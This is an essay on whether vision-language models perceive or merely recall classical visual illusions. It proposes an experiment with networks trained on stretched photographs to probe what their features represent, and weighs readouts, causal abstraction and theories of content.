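Models that take in images and answer in words have also been trained on text about the famous illusions, so simply asking them which line looks longer may not test what they perceive. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that GPT-5 and a Gemini model always gave the standard answer to a Müller-Lyer question, even when the picture contained arrowheads but no lines. Changing the original figure also reduced some models' accuracy far more than changing a control figure did. The models evidently recognised the figure and recalled the answer.

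In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tried to separate seeing from recalling in two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The experiment used new drawings of 25 illusions, each with a control version that lacked the elements causing the illusion and another version that reversed them. When a figure with two lines is reversed, the other line should look longer, so a model that prefers to answer "top" would agree with the illusion in half of the cases.

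Watanabe asked about each picture in eight ways and collected 460,800 answers. When asked which line is actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. When asked which line looks longer, it gave illusory answers again, even if the prompt had just stated that the lines were equal. For the Müller-Lyer figure, whenever Sonnet named one of the lines after being told they were equal, it named the one that looks longer to people.

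With the vertical-horizontal figure, by contrast, neither model's answers followed the orientation of the lines after the prompt stated the truth. When Sonnet named a line, it named the predicted one exactly half the time. The models could usually detect real differences in length in these displays, choosing correctly 87% of the time when one line was 10% longer. Watanabe cautions that the predicted direction for the reversed version of this figure is uncertain, which weakens the result somewhat.

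Even the positive results are hard to interpret. For five figures, including the Kanizsa triangle, the models also gave the illusory answer to control drawings that do not cause the illusion in people. For the others, the models may have learned how people describe such pictures. Watanabe says the data cannot distinguish this from an effect that resembles human perception. A question containing a word such as "looks" can be read as asking about human experience, and a model can answer that correctly without misrepresenting the lines.

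Other recent studies look for illusions inside models without asking the models questions. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) mentions a 2025 study in which models that generate images by removing noise showed human-like shifts in brightness, and a 2026 study in which networks trained to reconstruct images from their edges filled in surfaces as people do. Neither effect shows how networks treat orientation.

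None of these tests found the vertical-horizontal illusion in a network. If Howe and Purves are right that the human illusion helps people estimate physical distances, the networks may lack it because they were trained to name objects, and such estimates help little with that task. A fairer test would train a network to estimate the physical lengths of things in outdoor photographs taken by a level camera, then use a readout that compares lines of different orientations.

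## What a test with stretched images can and cannot show

No published experiment appears to have trained networks on uniformly stretched photographs to find out what their features refer to, so the test described here is a proposal. Parts of it have been done, mostly in engineering work that treats stretching as a nuisance.

### Stretched images in earlier work

Many networks accept only square images, but most photographs are not square, as *Patch n' Pack* (2023) confirms for ImageNet and two other large collections. Engineers have often squashed the image to fit. One method in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) scales every candidate region of a photograph to 227 by 227 pixels, so a standing person and a long car both reach the network as squares. Newer systems are designed to limit this distortion. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025)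 says that resizing images to a fixed square can make text unreadable, and describes cutting the image into several crops to avoid this. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a model that nearly preserves each image's proportions. With patches 16 pixels wide and an image 512 pixels wide, the distortion in width is at most 15/512, or about 3%.

In *NARAIM*, Gallo Fernández, van der Klis and colleagues (2024) ran the closest comparison to the proposed test. They trained one transformer on crops distorted into squares and others on images with their original proportions. Each network learned to predict the next patch of an image, and a readout then learned to name the object from the frozen network's activations. The network trained on distorted images named 54.7% of objects correctly, and the best of the others named 56.8%. The networks also differed in how they encoded position and how much of each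 photograph they received, so the stretch may not explain the whole gap. The comparison also doesn't show what any feature refers to, because it measures only accuracy at naming objects.

*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) controls what a network sees during training, an approach taken from experiments on animals. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) reports that networks trained from scratch on a distortion such as noise or low contrast outperformed people on that distortion but performed poorly on others. A network trained only at a stretch of 1.25 might therefore do badly when the stretch changes, whatever its features refer to.

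Two more results suggest that the test is feasible. *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery* (2015) tested AlexNet on images of a small black rectangle in 36 positions and 12 aspect ratios. The aspect ratio alone explained less than 10% of the variance in the activations of a late convolutional layer, but 37% in a layer near the output. *Restoring Aspect Ratio Distortion of Natural Images With Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) trained a network to estimate how much a photograph had been stretched. Its estimates were within 1.4% on average, compared with about 13% for people. Photographs therefore contain enough clues to recover the stretch, although a network trained only to name objects may not use them.

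### The three networks

The researcher trains three kinds of network from scratch on the same photographs and labels:

- an ordinary network, on unstretched photographs;
- a stretched network, on photographs all stretched by 1.25;
- a mixed network, on photographs each stretched by a random factor between 0.67 and 1.5.

The researcher can use four copies of each network and a circular mask, as Henderson and Serences did. In this test, the mask also keeps the network from using the photograph's border as a clue to the stretch.

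Leaving out the usual random changes to training images may have lowered their networks' accuracy. The correct label was among the top five guesses only about 60% of the time. This experiment can keep most of those changes. Left-right flips don't change an image's height or width, and random crops add no stretching if their proportions are fixed. Fixing the proportions may reduce performance only slightly. In *The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound* (2025), doing so left performance on one diagnostic task unchanged and lowered it on another by 0.005, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

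The mixed network's random stretch factors can follow the rule that standard cropping uses for aspect ratios. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) describes this rule as drawing ratios evenly on a logarithmic scale, so stretching by 1.2 is as likely as squashing by 1.2.

Enlarging a photograph vertically blurs its horizontal edges, and a network could learn to estimate the stretch from the blur. The researcher should therefore start from large originals, shrink them all, and make sure they all end up with the same blur. A network could also use the coloured fringes that lenses produce. *Visual Chirality* (2020) describes how a network trained to judge the relative positions of image regions "cheated" by using these fringes. If the mixed network used them to estimate the stretch, it would still be getting real information about shape, but it would lose this ability in computer-generated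 scenes without fringes, so the test should include some of those scenes.

Correcting for the stretch helps the mixed network only if the labels require it to distinguish things that differ mainly in outline. The labels should therefore include separate categories for oval dishes and round plates made of the same materials.

### Six ellipses but only four images

The test figures are ellipses with ratios of 0.8, 1 and 1.25, each shown with and without the stretch.

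| Ratio in the world | Ratio in the image without the stretch | Ratio in the image with a stretch of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.56 |

On a blank background, the stretched ellipse of ratio 0.8 and the unstretched circle are identical pixel for pixel, and so are the stretched circle and the unstretched ellipse of ratio 1.25. No network could respond differently to the images in either pair, so an identical response would not be evidence for any view.

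A researcher can make a stretched ellipse distinguishable from an unstretched circle by placing the figures in scenes. Suppose one picture shows an oval dish on a kitchen wall and another shows a round plate, each beside a door and a person. Stretching the whole first picture vertically can give the dish the same round outline as the plate, but it also makes the door and the person too tall. A network that can use such clues could respond to the two outlines differently.

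### Four measurements

The researcher begins with tuning curves, which show how strongly a feature responds to each aspect ratio. Plain ellipses of many sizes and colours are enough to find features that respond to the ratio. The researcher then measures the same features in unstretched and stretched scenes. Let r₁ be the image ratio that a feature responds to most strongly in unstretched scenes, and r₂ the one it responds to most strongly in scenes stretched by 1.25. A simple measure of correction is

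c = ln(r₂/r₁) / ln 1.25.

If the feature follows the image ratio, the peak stays where it is and c is 0. If the feature follows the ratio in the world, r₂ is 1.25 times r₁ and c is 1. A peak that moved from 1.00 to 1.12 would give a c of about 0.5. As a check, scenes squashed to 0.8 of their height should move the peak the other way. If they move it the same way, the feature is probably just sensitive to clutter around the ellipse.

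The researcher then trains two readouts on the same activations, one to report the ellipse's ratio in the world and the other its ratio in the image. The test needs readouts as well as tuning curves because the two methods can give different results. The conference abstract *Do deep neural networks perceive contextual visual illusions?* gives preliminary results for networks trained on ImageNet. Individual responses followed the physical size of a target and did not depend on its surroundings, but decoding from whole layers revealed effects like human illusions in the deeper layers.

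Interventions can show where in the network a correction takes place. Suppose the mixed network has learned to correct for the stretch, and a small controller uses its activations to set the gap between two gripper fingers. The researcher takes the outline feature's activation for a dish of ratio 0.8 in a scene stretched by 1.25 and copies it into the network as it processes an unstretched scene with an object 30 cm wide. If the feature holds the image ratio, which is 1, and later layers divide it by the stretch, which is also 1 in the new scene, the fingers will open to 30 cm. If the feature already holds the corrected ratio of 0.8, they will open to 24 cm.

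Finally, the researcher removes the stretch and checks how many labels each network still gets right. The researcher then repeats the earlier gripper test with each frozen network, training a controller at a stretch of 1.25 and testing it on an unstretched hoop 30 cm across. As before, a controller attached to the stretched network should set the fingers to 24 cm. A controller attached to the mixed network should also set them to 24 cm if it relies on image ratios, but to 30 cm if it relies on corrected ratios. The controller could not have learned the correction itself, because the stretch never varied during its training.

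If the controller keeps getting feedback, it will presumably adapt. Landau and Keren discuss a related case, the imaginary "Swampman", an exact copy of an ordinary person who is created by accident and has no history. Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first and would gain it as he learned from feedback. On such an account, the content of the network's features could change while the controller adapts. The researcher could plot the fingers' errors trial by trial, but the plot would not show on which trial the content changed.

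### What each view implies

A theory of content predicts what a network will do only when combined with assumptions about what training rewards. In the table, an asterisk marks cells where all the views predict the same data and differ, if at all, only in how they describe it. "The feature" is the one that responds to round outlines. The column on the circle covers the view that the feature can be wrong about its normal cause every time.

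| Result | Refers to the image pattern | Refers to its normal cause | Refers to a circle in the world | Refers by its role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched network: a dish of ratio 0.8 activates the feature in training | right* | right* | wrong* | no verdict for a plain classifier* |
| Stretched network: an unstretched hoop activates the feature | right* | wrong* | right* | no verdict for a plain classifier* |
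| Stretched network: both readouts are equally accurate while the stretch is on | expected* | expected* | expected* | expected* |
| Stretched network: the trained controller sets 24 cm for a 30 cm hoop | controller wrong* | feature wrong* | controller wrong* | feature wrong* |
| Mixed network: the feature follows the image ratio in every scene (c near 0) | expected | no precise shape to refer to | possible, but wrong at every stretch except 1 | expected if no task needs the true shape |
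| Mixed network: the feature follows the ratio in the world (c near 1) | counts against | expected if the labels reward it | right, so no regular error remains | expected if a task needs the true shape |

Every row about the stretched network has asterisks. That part of the experiment is still worth running because it would show whether the network has a usable outline feature and how it behaves when the stretch is removed. But it could not show whether the feature represented the hoop correctly.

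Differences in precision would not show which view is right either. If round things are common in photographs, the stretched network's outline features may be most precise near an image ratio of 1.25. That would be consistent with both views, as it was for the networks trained on rotated photographs.

### Why a readout cannot settle the question

A readout seems to offer a direct answer, because it turns activations into a number that anyone can compare with the object. But the researcher chose what the number means when choosing the labels. Suppose a readout for the stretched network multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and reports the logarithm of the ratio. For every training image,

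ln(ratio in the world) = ln(ratio in the image) − ln 1.25.

The readout trained on world ratios can therefore use the same weights as the one trained on image ratios and subtract 0.22 at the end. For the unstretched hoop, the world-ratio readout gives 0.8 and the image-ratio readout gives 1. The network's activations are identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the constant. It doesn't show whether the network misperceives the hoop, as 0.8 would suggest, or sees it correctly, as 1 would suggest.

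Goldstein and Levinstein point out that readouts are relevant to representation on theories that equate representing something with carrying information about it, but when the stretch is constant, the activations carry the same information about both ratios. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the general risk that a readout trained to detect one property may instead detect another that correlates with it. For example, some readouts trained to detect whether sentences were true seem to have learned something that matched truth only in the training sentences. Testing on a wider range of sentences can expose this. But for the network trained on stretched images, no picture with the same stretch can separate the two ratios, and the views disagree about the right answer for any picture that does.

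For the mixed network, the stretch varies, so no single constant links the image ratio to the world ratio. If its activations carried only the image ratio, a readout trained on world ratios would be off by roughly 20% on average for stretches between 0.67 and 1.5. A much smaller error would show that the activations also carry information about the stretch.

Even then, the network might not have a feature for the ratio in the world. It could represent the image ratio in one direction and the stretch in another, and the readout could subtract one from the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing, so later layers might not use the information at all. The copying experiment matters because of these two possibilities.

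*Representation in large language models* adds a comparison with the first stage of visual cortex. Cells there respond most directly to patterns on the retina, but the brain then processes their signals as information about objects. If that description is right, finding that an outline feature responds to image ratios would not show that it refers to those ratios.

### Whether causal abstraction avoids the problem

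A researcher can try to match the network's mechanism to a simpler algorithm instead of attaching a readout. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing any variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* combines causal abstraction with three conditions for saying that a state represents a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state could misrepresent the property.

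This improves on readouts because it requires the network to use the state. But it can't distinguish between the following two algorithms for the stretched network. One calculates the image ratio and answers "serving dish" if it is between 0.95 and 1.05. The other divides that ratio by 1.25 and gives the same answer if the result is between 0.76 and 0.84. Any change to the variable in one algorithm corresponds to a change in the other, so if one matches the network, both do. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* states the general result that any one-to-one relabelling of a system's states preserves its causal structure. It also assumes that the network's inputs and outputs already have content and sets aside how they got it. That leaves out most of the question about the stretched network, since we want to know whether its input counts as a picture of a dish or as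 a grid with a round pattern in it.

Researchers have a separate reason to limit how states may correspond to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if there are no such limits. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. A common remedy is to allow only linear correspondences. This excludes many contrived matches, but dividing by 1.25 is linear, so both algorithms remain possible.

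Causal abstraction also has trouble accounting for misrepresentation. If the feature's variable is the object's true ratio, the unstretched hoop is an exception, whereas the image ratio matches without exceptions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* acknowledges that we may have to prefer a less accurate algorithm to a more accurate one in order to call something a misrepresentation. It suggests that the less accurate one might be simpler, might be what the larger system corrects itself towards, or might predict new cases better. The classifier does not correct itself after training, and the image ratio predicts better for new stretches. So the only independent considerations the paper offers favour the image ratio for the stretched network, if they favour anything. For a mixed network whose features follow the ratio in the world, they would favour that ratio.

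### Defining representation by what can be recovered

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, propose to define what a state represents by what can be recovered from it, whatever caused it. If h is a pattern of activations and π is a procedure for recovering a signal, then h represents s if and only if

π(h) = s.

Many different patterns of activation can represent the same thing. To show this, researchers added noise to networks' activations and searched for an image whose activations were as close as possible to the noisy ones. In the lower layers of VGG-19, the search recovered the original photographs almost perfectly even when the correlation between the noisy and original activations was only about 0.3.

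Their procedure needs no labels, but it does not avoid the problem with readouts, because it searches among images and can only return an image. If the researcher applies it to the stretched network's activations for the unstretched hoop, it should produce an image with a round outline. It could not recover a ratio in the world from those activations, or even from the brain of someone looking at a plate.

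Onoo and colleagues' definition does allow other kinds of signal. The researcher chooses what counts as a signal, and also a reference mapping that gives the correct signal for each input. A state misrepresents if the signal recovered from it differs from the correct one. In their example of the Müller-Lyer illusion, the signal is whether one line is noticeably longer, the person's report is the recovery procedure, and measurement gives the correct answer. A classifier doesn't report shape, so the researcher has to supply the recovery procedure as well. The stretched network is right about the hoop if the signal is the ratio in the image, but wrong if the signal is the ratio in the world and the researcher fits the procedure to stretched images. The definition lets us state each verdict precisely, but we have to make these choices first.

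### Results that would count against a view

The clearest possible result is a mixed network with a c near 1 whose tuning peaks also move the other way in squashed scenes. The image-pattern view is attractive for the stretched network because all the feature's causes share a round outline in the grid. In this mixed network, a round outline would activate the feature in one scene and not in another, and the causes would instead share a ratio in the world. A defender of the view could reply that the feature refers to a pattern in the whole picture, made up of the outline and everything that indicates the stretch, but there would be endlessly many such patterns, and the only obvious thing they would have in common is the shape of the object.

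However, we could infer little about the stretched network from this result. The mixed network would have gained a form of constancy, which some tracking theorists take as the mark of reference to the world, but nothing in the stretched network's training would have encouraged it. A philosopher could therefore consistently hold that the mixed network's features refer to shapes in the world while the stretched network's refer to image patterns.

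A c near 0 in the mixed network would be weaker evidence, because training on those labels may not have rewarded the network for correcting for the stretch. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 155 models and found that performance on shape constancy diverged clearly from performance on colour and size constancy, so one kind of constancy doesn't guarantee another. The researcher should repeat the training with a task that requires true proportions, such as setting the gripper at every stretch. If the network succeeds at that task but copying the outline feature shows that later layers do the correcting, the outline feature holds the image ratio. That would count against the claim that the feature is where the network registers the object's true shape, although on the role view it could still contribute to a state that refers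 to that shape.

The view that the feature refers to circles is the hardest to test. Mendelovici's example of the heavy dictionary suggests looking for a mistake that makes sense only if the system represents something other than what it normally responds to. A network with built-in rotation symmetry might make one, because it must respond in the same way to an outline before and after a quarter turn in the grid. If it trains on stretched photographs, a wheel appears as a tall ellipse of ratio 1.25, and a long platter of ratio 0.64 appears as a wide ellipse of ratio 0.8. These are the same outline turned on its side, so the network could not tell the wheel from the platter by shape. This confusion is easy to explain if the network treats each image as showing an object's real proportions, in which case a round pattern stands for a circle, but it is just as easy to explain if the features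 refer only to patterns in the grid.
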